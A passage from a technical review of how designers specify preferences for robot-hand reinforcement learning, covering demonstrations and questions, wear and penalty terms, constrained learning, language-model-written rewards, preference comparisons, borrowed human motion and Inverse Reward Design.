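Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an arm carried a pointed utensil near a stove, a person and an overhead rack, and in the other, coffee near a laptop and a person. Each simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations and neglected one or two of the four features that mattered. Four other objects served as distractions.

The standard method also starts from the demonstrations and picks informative questions, but it doesn't correct its beliefs about neglected features first. Across 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the new method scored on average 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrator of the utensil task had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages are a better guide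 to what a designer should expect, since that gain was picked from many combinations.

If the program mistakenly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and has to recover it through questions. Telling people to focus on one feature also has a drawback, because their answers then give no information about how to balance that feature against the others. In the simulations with one neglected feature, this guidance helped at first, but the score later declined.

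The user study separated the effect of the starting beliefs from that of telling people where to focus. Twelve people answered ten questions about each of two coffee-carrying tasks under every combination of starting beliefs and guidance. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The guidance also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. People didn't significantly prefer it overall, and some disliked having to ignore the other goals.

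These conditions favoured the method. A simulated demonstrator, rather than the participants, supplied the faulty demonstrations, and the researchers told the program which features were neglected instead of having it infer them. People who answered questions reported much less physical effort than those who had guided the robot arm in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100), but their overall workload was not significantly lower.

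In a final example, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, the standard method was still choosing paths after ten questions that brought the knife substantially closer to the cat, while the new method kept it away. When the demonstrations had neglected whether the knife pointed at the cat, the methods behaved alike. Even random questions worked, because the available paths already included many knife directions.

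The same approach could help with a robot hand, for example by asking people whether spare fingers may touch a hot pan. But the program can only ask about features that someone has thought to put on its list. People also have to be able to judge those features. They can see a knife pass near a cat in a video, but they can't see force, so the designer would have to display it or let them feel it.

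### Little evidence on wear

Nobody appears to have tested whether demonstrations reduce wear on a robot hand. A test would compare policies trained with and without demonstrations on the same machine and measure the heat or damage each causes. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* calls for standard endurance tests, statistics on failures in use, and controllers that spread load across the fingers to limit wear. It also warns that reports of completed tasks can hide excessive force and damage.

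Most of the available measurements come from hands repeating a scripted movement. *ORCA* (2025), *Ruka-v2* (2026) and *Aero Hand Open* (2026) each report such a test of a new hand, and Shaw and colleagues used one to compare the LEAP and Allegro hands.

| Hand | Scripted movement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 2,250 grasps over 2.5 hours | no breakage or overheating |
| Ruka-v2 | finger and wrist movements over 5 hours | all motors stayed within safe temperatures |
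| Aero Hand Open | more than 400,000 openings and closings, over 90 hours | no cable failure |
| LEAP | lifting a 25 g toy five times a second for an hour | small, steady position error |
| Allegro | same as LEAP | a motor overheated and the finger began to fail after 15 minutes |

*Aero Hand Open* concludes that cable wear is not a practical limit for that hand. This is good evidence that tendons can last, but opening and closing a hand strains it less than striking a table or forcing a jammed object. LEAP and Allegro made the same movement with a load a person would barely notice, so the contrast between them also shows how much wear depends on the machine.

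Most reports on learned policies are anecdotal. In *DeXtreme* (2022), an Allegro hand turned a cube using policies trained in simulation. The researchers smoothed each command by moving only part of the way from the old target to the new one, and they considered the motion very gentle. The ribbon cables in the fingers could still break or burn, and the team had to replace them regularly. High friction also made the fingers push aggressively when the cube got stuck.

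The researchers slowed the hand further on the real robot to protect it. In training, the target had moved 15% of the remaining distance to the command at each step, and they lowered this to 10%. After ten steps towards a constant new command, the target would have covered about 65% of the distance instead of 80%. The change required no retraining or human recording.

Recording demonstrations can also wear out a hand. Shaw and colleagues say that remote operation, imitation and reinforcement learning are all hard on the hardware, especially when an arm carries the hand and knocks it into tables and objects. The total wear from a method that uses demonstrations therefore includes the wear from recording them.

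*LAMP* (2026) comes closest to measuring a benefit from recorded motion. It trains a small network on demonstrations to predict how the hand will move next, and the policy then adjusts that prediction instead of commanding each joint directly. On four real tasks, imitation alone succeeded in 56% of attempts on average, and further practice raised this to 99%. The researchers measured the jitter in the hand's commands $a_t$ as

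$$J = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2} \lVert a_{t+2} - 2a_{t+1} + a_t\rVert$$

For a single joint, the commands 0, 1, 2 give zero jitter because the joint moves steadily, while 0, 1, 0 give a jitter of 2 because it reverses. Policies that adjusted the predicted motion had much less jitter than policies that commanded the joints directly.

Both kinds of policy learned from the same demonstrations, so the comparison shows the effect of how a policy uses demonstrations, not the effect of having them. Imitating a person does not guarantee smooth motion, since the policies that commanded joints directly shook noticeably even before reinforcement learning began. Less jitter probably reduces gear wear, but the researchers did not measure temperature or damage. Walking robots used less energy when they copied a dog, which suggests that imitation may also reduce heat in a robot hand, though a hand can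 overheat even while it holds something still.

Motor heat would be the easiest effect to test first. Wearing out a cable could take hundreds of hours, but the motors in the Ruka-v2 test did most of their warming in about the first 30 minutes. Researchers could compare motor currents and temperatures for two equally successful policies on the same hand, one trained with demonstrations and one without, within an afternoon.

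## Writing the preferences down when no one can demonstrate the task

Nobody can demonstrate how a hand with two thumbs should open a jar, or how to spin a pen faster than human fingers can move. Demonstrations also show little about wear on the robot, even for tasks people do every day. In these cases the designer has to express the missing preferences as words, formulas or limits, and can either do this directly or have a language model write the reward.

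### The usual penalty terms

Designers most often subtract penalties from the reward at every step. In the common forms below, $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$, $q_j$ its angle, $\dot q_j$ its speed, $a_{j,t}$ the command it receives at step $t$, and $F$ a contact force.

| Penalty on | Typical form | Stands in for | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | $\sum_j \tau_j^2$ | motor heat | fast, light movements |
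| Power | $\sum_j \lvert \tau_j \dot q_j \rvert$ | energy use | heat from squeezing without moving |
| Joint speed | $\sum_j \lvert \dot q_j \rvert$ | rubbing in gears and tendons | a hard, motionless grip |
| Change of command | $\sum_j (a_{j,t} - a_{j,t-1})^2$ | shaking | steady pressure in a bad direction |
| Joint limits | $\sum_j \max(0,\, q_j - q_j^{\max})$, and likewise for the minimum | joints forced against their stops | odd poses within the range |
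| Contact force | $\max(0,\, F - F^{\max})$ | damage to the hand, the object or a person | light contact with the wrong thing |

No row measures how plausible the motion looks. Effort penalties can even make it look stranger. In Ding and colleagues' two-handed tasks, the penalties made the hands stiff.

Small choices in a formula change what it rewards. *RLMM-Flow* (2026) penalizes sudden changes in the paths of spheres that cover every link of the robot, so that a smooth fingertip cannot hide a jerking elbow. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) turns the penalty on changing commands into a positive reward, which for a group of $n$ joints is

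$$\frac{\omega}{n}\sum_{j} \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert a_{j,t}-a_{j,t-1}\rvert}{\sigma}\right)$$

Dividing by $n$ stops a group from counting more because it has more joints. This term also stays between 0 and $\omega$, so a single violent step can't outweigh the rest of the reward. But the term differs little between large changes and very large ones, since a change of $3\sigma$ earns 5% of the maximum and a change of $6\sigma$ earns 0.2%. A robot that never changes its command earns the full amount.

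### Why the weights are hard to set

Each penalty needs a weight that converts radians per second or newtons into units of task reward. Nobody knows in advance how many radians of finger travel should offset the reward for picking up a hammer.

Kedia and colleagues penalize joint speed, multiplying the summed speed of the finger joints by 0.003 and that of the arm joints by 0.03. If all 22 finger joints moved at 1 radian per second throughout a 600-step attempt, the finger penalty would total about 40, while bringing the tool to a single target pose earns a bonus of 1,000. Like the joint-speed penalty in the hammer task, this one can do little more than decide between motions that otherwise earn nearly the same reward.

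A much larger weight causes a different problem. Suppose a hand has to unscrew a lid, success earns a reward of 10 (an invented number), and the designer subtracts $w$ times the total effort.

| Policy | Chance of success | Effort | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 20 | $9 - 20w$ |
| Forceful | 95% | 60 | $9.5 - 60w$ |
| Motionless | 0% | 0 | $0$ |
| Beginner | 5% | 50 | $0.5 - 50w$ |

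The careful policy beats the forceful one once $w$ exceeds 0.0125. Once $w$ exceeds 0.45, the hand does best by doing nothing. At $w = 0.5$, for example, the careful policy returns $-1$ and the forceful policy returns $-20.5$. The designer still seems to have a wide range of values to choose from between 0.0125 and 0.45.

For a beginner, the penalty for flailing already exceeds the reward once $w$ is above 0.01. At $w = 0.02$, the careful policy has the highest return of the four, at 8.6, but a beginner's return is $-0.5$, which it can improve immediately by keeping still. In this example, every weight high enough to favour the careful motion also discourages the practice needed to find it.

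One remedy, as with RotateIt's rotation penalty, is to add the penalties later. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, first train on the task reward alone. When progress levels off, they gradually move to the full reward

$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}$$

On four simulated manipulation tasks, the behaviour reward covered jerk, effort and changes of command. Policies trained with $w = 0.25$ from the start succeeded in 62.1% of attempts on average, compared with 97.6% when the behaviour terms were added in a second stage.

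The two-stage policies also earned more of the same final reward, 0.349 per step against 0.282 with ordinary training. So ordinary training had failed to find better policies, and the weight of 0.25 did not itself make idleness the best choice. At $w = 0.75$, success was close to zero with either method, even though the two-stage policies had practised the task without penalties before that weight took effect. This suggests that the reward at that weight did favour neglecting the task.

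In Freitag and colleagues' tests, the timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough. Even the earliest switch they tried beat training on everything at once. The designer still has to choose the final weight, and the method doesn't determine how much jerk is too much.

### Limits instead of prices

A designer who knows how much force a finger can take may prefer to state that figure directly. *Constrained reinforcement learning* does this by solving

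$$\max_\pi\; \eta(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\pi) \le d_i$$

where each $C_i$ is a cost, such as average effort, and $d_i$ is the most the designer will accept. A common method trains the policy on $\eta(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i C_i(\pi)$ and adjusts the weights as it goes, much as Wen and colleagues' method does:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big[0,\; \lambda_i + \kappa\,(C_i(\pi) - d_i)\big]$$

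where $\kappa$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare. In the lid example, an effort limit of 25 rules out the forceful policy and leaves the careful one as the best of the rest, without anyone having to find a value for $w$.

Most such limits apply to averages. If 99 attempts reach a peak force of 5 newtons and one reaches 400, the average is just under 9, which satisfies a limit of 10, but the one attempt may still break a finger. Freitag and colleagues raise a different objection, that energy use and smoothness have no natural threshold and a designer just wants less energy use and more smoothness. I would set limits on motor temperature and contact force, which cause damage above a certain level, and use a penalty in the reward to discourage fidgeting.

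Another option is to make the unwanted motion impossible. Kedia and colleagues narrowed the sideways range of the fingers for this reason, to keep the policy out of poses in which the fingers could collide and damage the real hand. The policy's output $a$ for each finger joint lies between −1 and 1, and the program converts it to a target angle:

$$\hat q = \frac{a+1}{2}\,(q_{\text{upper}} - q_{\text{lower}}) + q_{\text{lower}}$$

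If a joint can swing 20 degrees either way and the designer sets the bounds at 10, the policy's most extreme output commands a swing of only 10 degrees. The policy can't command a pose outside those bounds, whatever the reward, but an outside force could still push the finger there.

The finished policy ran 120 times on the real robot, with 12 tools and 24 tasks. The researchers attributed 43.7% of the failures to the camera system losing track of the tool, 34.5% to the hand dropping it, 18.2% to the hand not turning it far enough, and 3.6% to a failed grasp. They attributed none to damage from colliding fingers. The narrowed range was meant to prevent such damage, but this result doesn't prove that it did, because the researchers' comparisons tested only the learning algorithm and the information available during training.

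Gupta and colleagues saw their three-finger pinch after restoring the full range, but they also trained for half as long as the original. Their EigenDEXplore policy gripped tools normally with the same range, so letting the fingers spread does not force the odd grip. The narrow range does not prevent every odd grip either, since Kuang and colleagues saw unnatural grasps from the original policy. The limit protects against one kind of damage that its designers foresaw, but it also rules out any good grip that needs widely spread fingers.

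### Whether a realistic body is enough

If human motion gets its look from muscles, tendons and effort, a sufficiently realistic body might move naturally without anyone specifying a style. Su and Gutierrez-Farewik (2023), in *Simulating human walking*, argue that learned movement looks less human when the simulation leaves out the properties of muscles and skeleton. At first they gave their own model no target speed, and it settled at 1.45 metres per second, a brisk human walk.

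Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, tested a similar idea on four simulated bodies with up to 90 muscles. No policy followed a recorded movement. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{speed}} - c_{\text{effort}} - c_{\text{pain}}$$

The speed term reached its maximum at 1.2 metres per second and stayed there, so walking faster earned nothing extra. The two costs were

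$$c_{\text{effort}} = \alpha(t)\sum_m a_m^3 + \frac{w_1}{M}\sum_m (u_m - u_m^{\text{prev}})^2 + w_2\, n_{\text{active}}$$

$$c_{\text{pain}} = w_3 \sum_i \tau_i^{\text{lim}} + w_4 \max\left(0,\; \frac{F}{W} - 1.2\right)$$

Here $a_m$ is the activity of muscle $m$, $u_m$ is the signal it receives, $M$ is the number of muscles, and $n_{\text{active}}$ is the number with activity above 15%. Because of the cube, one muscle at 0.4 is penalized four times as much as two muscles at 0.2. "Pain" means mechanical load that could injure someone. It covers the torque $\tau_i^{\text{lim}}$ with which a joint presses against its limit, and any ground force $F$ above 1.2 times body weight $W$.

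The researchers added the pain penalty because a body penalized only for effort can keep its leg straight with less muscle activity by overextending the knee and resting on the joint's limit. That would hurt a person.

They also encountered the idle-beginner problem. An effort penalty strong enough to produce efficient walking later in training made training collapse when applied early on. They therefore let the penalty's weight, $\alpha(t)$, rise while the body walked well and fall when it didn't.

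The table gives the share of the walking cycle in which the average hip, knee and ankle angles stayed within one standard deviation of human measurements.

| Simulated body | Muscles | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (two-dimensional) | 18 | 67% |
| Three-dimensional | 22 | 73% |
| Three-dimensional | 90 | 50% |
| Three-dimensional, simpler muscle physics | 80 | 43% |

These figures come from the most human-like policy found for each body, so a typical training run would do worse. The measure is also strict, since a natural gait loses points if its angles are slightly shifted. An older controller built from hand-designed reflexes matched people about as well on the flat body (68%), but on uneven ground new to both, it covered only 2.5 metres while the learned policy covered 10.4.

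The match with people was worst when Schumacher and colleagues kept the bodies but rewarded only speed, so physical realism alone did not produce a human-like gait. Some of the other energy penalties they tried gave low muscle activity but a less human gait. The quality of the simulated body probably matters too, since the 80-muscle body swayed from side to side and had simpler tendons than the 90-muscle one. The two bodies also differ in muscle layout and foot contact, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tendons.

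The method still relied on human data, because the researchers chose $w_1$ to $w_4$ by comparing the resulting gaits with average human ones. They used one set of weights for all four bodies, which is far less information than a recording of every joint, but they still had to know what walking looks like. There is no such average for a hand with two thumbs.

The study covered walking and running and did not control the arms. A similar reward for a robot hand could replace the pain term with penalties on torque against the joint stops and excess fingertip force, which are meaningful for any machine. The penalties on muscle use would transfer less well, because they describe what is easy for a person rather than a motor.

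### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can write reward terms much faster than an engineer, and it may cover concerns that an engineer forgot. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a four-fingered Allegro hand with touch-sensing fingertips. The hand had to keep an object clear of the palm and turn it about three axes, with the palm facing up or down.

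The method built on Eureka, a 2023 method in which a language model writes reward code and revises it based on training results. The model received a short description of the task and part of the simulator's code, then wrote four reward functions per round for five rounds. After each round, a brief training run scored every function by how many small turns the hand completed, and the best one went back to the model with statistics on each of its terms. The best function overall was used to train a policy for 8 billion steps in simulation. A second policy learned to copy the first using only touch and joint sensors, and then ran on the real hand.

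The researchers had to make two changes to Eureka's prompt to get usable code. The simulator had more than 70 variables, so they listed each one's name and type, which reduced coding errors. They also let the language model scale the success bonus and failure penalty, whereas Eureka had added a fixed bonus afterwards. With GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, no reward worked unless the prompt included both changes.

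The comparison was a reward that human engineers had carefully tuned for the same task. Real attempts lasted at most 30 seconds.

| Author of the reward | Variables used | Full turns, simulation | Full turns, real hand | Seconds before failure, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 66 | 4.92 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 5.46 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 5.48 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
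| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 5.26 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

The best machine-written reward gave 38% more rotation and 25% longer attempts on the real hand. In simulation, the machine-written rewards had produced faster turning but earlier drops. Field and colleagues suggest that the fast policies had become sensitive to small changes in contact, which hurt them in simulation, where the fingertips were rigid, but helped them catch slips with the real hand's soft fingertips.

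### Preferences nobody requested

The human-written reward penalizes joint torque, mechanical work and straying from the starting hand pose. The best rewards from the five language models have none of these penalties. They include terms for the object's position and orientation, good contacts and success, and most also penalize failure.

The models could not penalize joint torque, because it was not on the list of variables they could use and the prompt forbade them to introduce new inputs. The list did include joint speeds and fingertip forces, so they could have penalized fast fingers or a hard squeeze, but the winning rewards do neither. The human reward does have a term for fingertip force, but it penalizes a total below twice the object's weight, which guards against dropping the object and does not prevent crushing it.

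The selection process works against such terms even when a model writes them. One intermediate reward from DeepSeek-R1 included a term for moving the object slowly. The model had just reduced the term's weight from 0.8 to 0.5 to make it less dominant in the total. The term then stayed almost constant during training, and the standard feedback includes advice to rescale, rewrite or discard any nearly constant term. Since only completed turns counted towards a reward's score, a term that protected the hand but led to slightly fewer turns would have lowered the reward's chance of selection.

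The researchers had also deliberately kept preferences out of the request. They found that more detailed descriptions introduced unwanted human biases, and settled on one that mentions moving the object by regrasping and repositioning the fingers. That was sensible for a fair comparison with the human reward, but some of those biases are preferences that a designer who cares how the hand moves would need to specify.

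All five winning rewards count "good contacts", a variable that engineers had already defined as a fingertip touching the object within a certain range of angles. The rewards therefore include an unstated human preference about proper contact, which the models took from the simulator's code.

Nobody measured torque, heat or human likeness in these experiments, so it is unclear whether the faster policies strain the hand more. The language models are also several generations old, and a current one might well write a torque penalty without being asked if torque were on the list. However, the loop would still score the model's work in the same way.

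Later systems include more preferences, mostly because people ask for them. *EvoNav* (2026), which writes rewards for mobile robots, instructs its language model to keep effective terms for safety distance, smoothness and efficiency. *PhySA* (2026) gives a walking humanoid separate rewards for looks and for smoothness because its designers had decided beforehand that both mattered. It also revises individual terms during training when progress stalls, whereas Eureka fixes the reward before the final run. *ROOT* (2026) searches for rewards that produce behaviours a user has specified. For dexterous hands, *GenDexHand* (2025) prompts a language model to write dense rewards for a Shadow hand, with a stated focus on clarity, efficient array code and correct data shapes.

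A possible exception is a 14-term reward for a four-legged robot in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026). The reward penalizes both torque and abrupt commands, but these terms are common enough in walking rewards that a language model could easily include them unprompted. Their presence therefore doesn't show whether anyone asked for them.

A simple experiment would be more informative than another leaderboard result. Researchers could repeat the Text2Touch procedure with motor torque and temperature among the available variables, ask only for rotation, and count how many first-draft rewards and how many final ones include terms that protect the hand. If the protective terms appear early and then vanish, the score is at fault. The designer could keep them by adding heat to the score, but only after recognizing that heat matters.

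## Judgments, borrowed motion and caution as substitutes for demonstrations

A designer who cannot demonstrate a task or think of every penalty in advance can get the missing preferences in other ways. People can compare motions they could never perform. Recordings of people doing other tasks contain habits that may carry over, and a video model can generate footage of a task nobody has recorded. A robot can also be cautious about anything its written reward does not cover.

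### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most people could watch a two-thumbed hand try twice to open a jar and pick the attempt that looks better. Scoring each attempt out of 100 consistently would be harder, so researchers usually ask for comparisons, as Ding and colleagues did for two-handed tasks.

The formula that Ding and colleagues used to turn such answers into scores comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. The model gives each motion a score $r$ and predicts that a judge will prefer motion $A$ to motion $B$ with probability

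$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If $A$ scores 1.5 and $B$ scores 0.5, the judge prefers $A$ with probability $4.48/(4.48+1.65) \approx 73\%$. The robot then trains using the learned scores as its reward.

The model assumes that judges apply one consistent standard. If they prefer $A$ to $B$ at odds of 3 to 1, and $B$ to $C$ at 3 to 1, they should prefer $A$ to $C$ at 9 to 1. They may not if they judge one pair by the thumb and another by the speed.

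Robotics researchers still rely on this model. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes it as a way to get a dense reward without designing one for camera images. *EvolvingGrasp* (2025) applies a related method to hand poses, moving a grasp generator towards preferred grasps and away from rejected ones. The preferred grasps may be those that work in simulation or match people's intuitions and habits.

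### Pairs that are too close to call

Training can require hundreds of comparisons or more, so some researchers replace human judges with a vision-language model, an AI that interprets images and text. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable five such models are. They gave the models pairs of frames from recordings of simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, and asked which frame showed more progress. The models could decline to answer.

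| Frames between the two images | No answer | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Out of 100 of the closest pairs, a designer would get about 15 right answers, 9 wrong answers and 76 blanks. People have similar trouble. Ding and colleagues' judges were unsure about half the time. Close pairs are likely to be common with robot hands, because two grasps may differ only in how far the little finger sticks out.

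SPEAR reduces the number of questions needed by predicting whether the judge will be able to answer. It multiplies that probability by how much the reward network should learn from the answer, and selects pairs of motions with a high product. On the drawer task, the robot reached 30% success after 960 questions, compared with 1,640 when pairs were chosen at random. *SENIOR* (2025) makes comparisons easier for human judges by choosing movements that go in clearly different directions. With both methods, judges may seldom see two motions that differ only in a detail, so the learned reward may never cover that detail.

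At the start of training, every attempt is aimless, so there is little to compare. SPEAR therefore begins with a rough reward that the vision-language model writes as code, then switches to the learned reward when progress stalls. Across six simulated gripper tasks, it averaged 88.9% success, compared with 65.1% for the method with random pairs.

These results concern task progress, which is easier to see than motion quality. In the training experiments, the judge compared single images, which can show whether a drawer is open but not whether the arm jerked. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that rewards and preferences from vision-language models are often too imprecise for training dexterous hands, and uses the model to plan the movement instead.

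### Good looks and a weak grip

Judges who watch a video cannot see force or motor heat. When Wu and colleagues trained a real robot arm with SPEAR, a main problem was that the arm could push too hard on things such as a drawer handle. They encouraged gentle contact through written rules that restricted where the arm could move and added a small penalty for commands that an obstruction kept it from completing.

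A grasp can also look human but fail to hold anything. In *SynManDex*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated grasps of 312 objects for the XHand, a five-fingered robot hand. They measured how many achieved force closure, meaning that the contacts can resist a push or twist from any direction. People and a vision-language model also rated how human the grasps looked, from 1 to 5, without being told which method had produced them. The last column of the table shows how often a real robot succeeded after training on each kind of grasp.

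| How the grasp was made | Human rating | AI rating | Force closure | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a human pose | 4.03 | 4.28 | 12.3% | 5 of 30 |
| Optimized for the robot alone | 2.74 | 2.86 | 79.1% | 11 of 30 |
| Started from a human pose, then optimized | 4.59 | 4.72 | 86.4% | 25 of 30 |

If a designer had used only the ratings as a reward, the copied poses would have scored higher than the poses optimized for the robot alone, even though most of the copied poses could not hold the object securely. In simulation, the fingers in the copied poses also sank 8.3 mm into the object. Human ratings would have led to the same mistake as the AI judge's, because both ranked the three methods in the same order.

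Shao and colleagues used the ratings only for evaluation. Combining a human starting pose with mechanical tests produced the grasps that scored highest on both looks and stability, so a designer did not have to choose between the two, at least for these objects.

### Motion borrowed from other tasks

The human poses in SynManDex came from a model trained on recordings of people handling objects, so nobody had to demonstrate each grasp. A similar model can guide a whole movement. Singh, Abbeel and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, trained a network on 1,000 recordings to predict where a person's fingertips will go next. During the robot's practice, the network receives the recent positions of the robot's fingertips and the shapes of nearby objects. The robot then earns

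$$r_{\text{track}} = -\lVert \hat{k}_{t+1} - k_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{k}_{t+1}$ is the predicted position of the fingertips and $k_{t+1}$ is where the robot actually puts them. The prediction starts from the robot's own situation, so it doesn't require a recording of the same task.

One task was to lift an object and drop it into a container, which nobody did in the recordings. The robot learned it from the tracking reward and a simple task reward, but did slightly worse than it did with a carefully designed dense reward. It failed to learn the task from the simple task reward alone. The same network also worked for three different robot hands on a grasping task.

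The human data clearly helped the search, but they may not have supplied a preference about how to release the object, because recordings of people picking things up contain little evidence of how people prefer to let go. All the experiments were in simulation, and nobody scored how human the motion looked.

Hong and Zhang (2026) used a related method in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a network to predict the object's motion as well as the hand's, and the robot earns reward for following both predictions. The reward for following the object's predicted path replaces terms that a designer would otherwise write for each task, such as a reward for lifting. The table compares this method with ordinary training that rewards the hand for reaching towards the object.

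| Task | Simulation, borrowed motion | Simulation, ordinary | Real robot, borrowed motion | Real robot, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 84% | 35% | 77% | 30% |
| Turning a hinged part | 66% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Grasping past an obstacle | 66% | 61% | 63% | 53% |

The borrowed motion also helped with unfamiliar objects, though less reliably. On the real robot, the success rate was 70% for hinged objects in the recordings and 35% for everyday hinged objects the network had never seen. When Hong and Zhang repeated the grasping task with three robot hands, success rates ranged from 69% to 77%.

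The gain was smallest when an obstacle stood in the way. In that case, the designers switched off the reward for following the prediction wherever the predicted motion would hit the obstacle, and they gave the robot a penalty of 20 for touching it. They also added a penalty to the ordinary training, which explains why it did nearly as well. The preference for avoiding collisions came from the penalty, not from the human recordings.

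The reward also gives little weight to how the fingers move. Matching the predicted finger joints adds at most 0.1 per step, while matching the wrist's position and rotation adds up to 2 and following the object adds up to 2 more. The borrowed finger pose can therefore do little more than decide between motions that otherwise score almost the same. Hong and Zhang reported success rates but did not measure whether the motion looked natural or was gentle on the hand.

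### Whether generated video carries human preferences

A designer with no suitable recordings could generate some with a video model. *DexMan* (Hsieh, Tu and colleagues, 2025) learns from ordinary video, real or generated. It reconstructs the objects in three dimensions, estimates how they and the person's hands move, and converts the hand motion into motion for a simulated humanoid robot with two Shadow hands. Reinforcement learning then trains corrections to this motion, with rewards for moving the object along its path in the video, imitating the person's hands and touching the object where the person did.

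The system succeeded in 27.4% of attempts based on 50 real videos and 39.0% of attempts based on 50 videos from Veo 3, Google's video generator. An attempt counted as a success if the object stayed within 3 cm and about 29 degrees of its path throughout. Without the contact reward, the rates fell to 7.2% and 7.8%.

The two sets of videos showed different tasks, so the higher rate does not mean that generated motion is a better guide. The published prompts for Veo specify simple actions, such as lifting a book and putting it down, with a fixed camera, both hands visible and nothing else in the scene. Such videos are probably easier to reconstruct and imitate.

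Generated videos may well contain human habits, since video models learn from footage of people. They also contain errors. In one Veo video, a person picks up a brush and rotates it to a writing position, but the brush passes through the hand as it turns. The robot learned to lift the brush but failed to turn it. Hsieh and colleagues blame both the impossible motion and the robot hand's limited dexterity.

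Simulated physics provides some protection, because a policy cannot learn to push a brush through a solid hand. Hsieh and colleagues show several cases in which training turned an implausible reference motion into a successful one. But if the person in a video holds a bottle in a way that is possible but that nobody would choose, the robot could copy that grip and still succeed, because the test only measures whether the object followed the path in the video.

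DexMan also includes a preference that its designers wrote by hand. It multiplies the reward for each contact by $1 + \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction a point on the robot's hand faces and the direction of the intended contact. A finger pad that faces the object gets a factor of 2, while the back of a finger gets 0. This discourages contacts like the one in Gupta and colleagues' three-finger pinch, regardless of what the video shows.

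Even so, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their system puts completing the task ahead of natural motion, and that the results differ from human movement. Nobody has tested how much of the difference comes from the videos. A designer could start by generating videos of tasks that people have already recorded, then comparing the finger poses and contacts in the two sets. Generated video would not help DexMan with a two-thumbed hand, because the system fits a model of an ordinary human hand to every hand in a video.

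### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot could also take into account that its designer may have forgotten something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers usually test a reward in particular situations, so the reward is good evidence about those situations but poor evidence about others.

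Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the ball arrives and whether the hand touches a pan. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote and $w$ the weights that would express what the designer really wants. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training, which gives

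$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the belief about $w$ before seeing the written reward, and $\beta$ is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over every reward the designer could have written.

If the simulator contains no pans, a reward that penalises touching pans produces the same behaviour in training as one that doesn't. A designer choosing between these two rewards is therefore 50% likely to leave the penalty out, whether or not they mind the robot touching pans. Its absence is no evidence of the designer's preference, so the robot should remain unsure about pans.

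The robot then chooses the path with the best worst case. Suppose the direct path to the ball's target earns 10 but brushes against a pan, while a detour earns 8. If touching the pan could be worth −20, 0 or 20, the direct path could earn anything from −10 to 30, so the robot takes the detour. The detour earns 2 less than the direct path if touching the pan turns out to be harmless, and 22 less if touching it would have been useful.

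Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world. The designer's reward covered dirt, grass and a target, and lava appeared only after training. Robots that used the inference entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when nothing in their sensor data was labelled as lava. The method worked less well when the data first went through a classifier trained only on familiar terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

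The experiment counted how many robots entered lava but did not measure how much reward they gave up by being careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. How much reward a robot gives up depends on how it defines the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, including the worst case for each state, the worst case for a whole path, and a comparison with a reference point. If the reference point is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is, which would make a robot hand safe but useless.

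Caution of this kind probably would not have stopped the fidgeting fingers in the ball task. The fingers moved throughout training, so the method assumes that the designer could have noticed and added a penalty. Suppose such a penalty would have cut the invented wear measure from 27 units to 0, and that a designer who minds about wear values each unit at −0.1. Leaving the penalty out then costs that designer 2.7. With $\beta = 1$, the designer would do so with probability

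$$\frac{e^{-2.7}}{1 + e^{-2.7}} \approx 6\%$$

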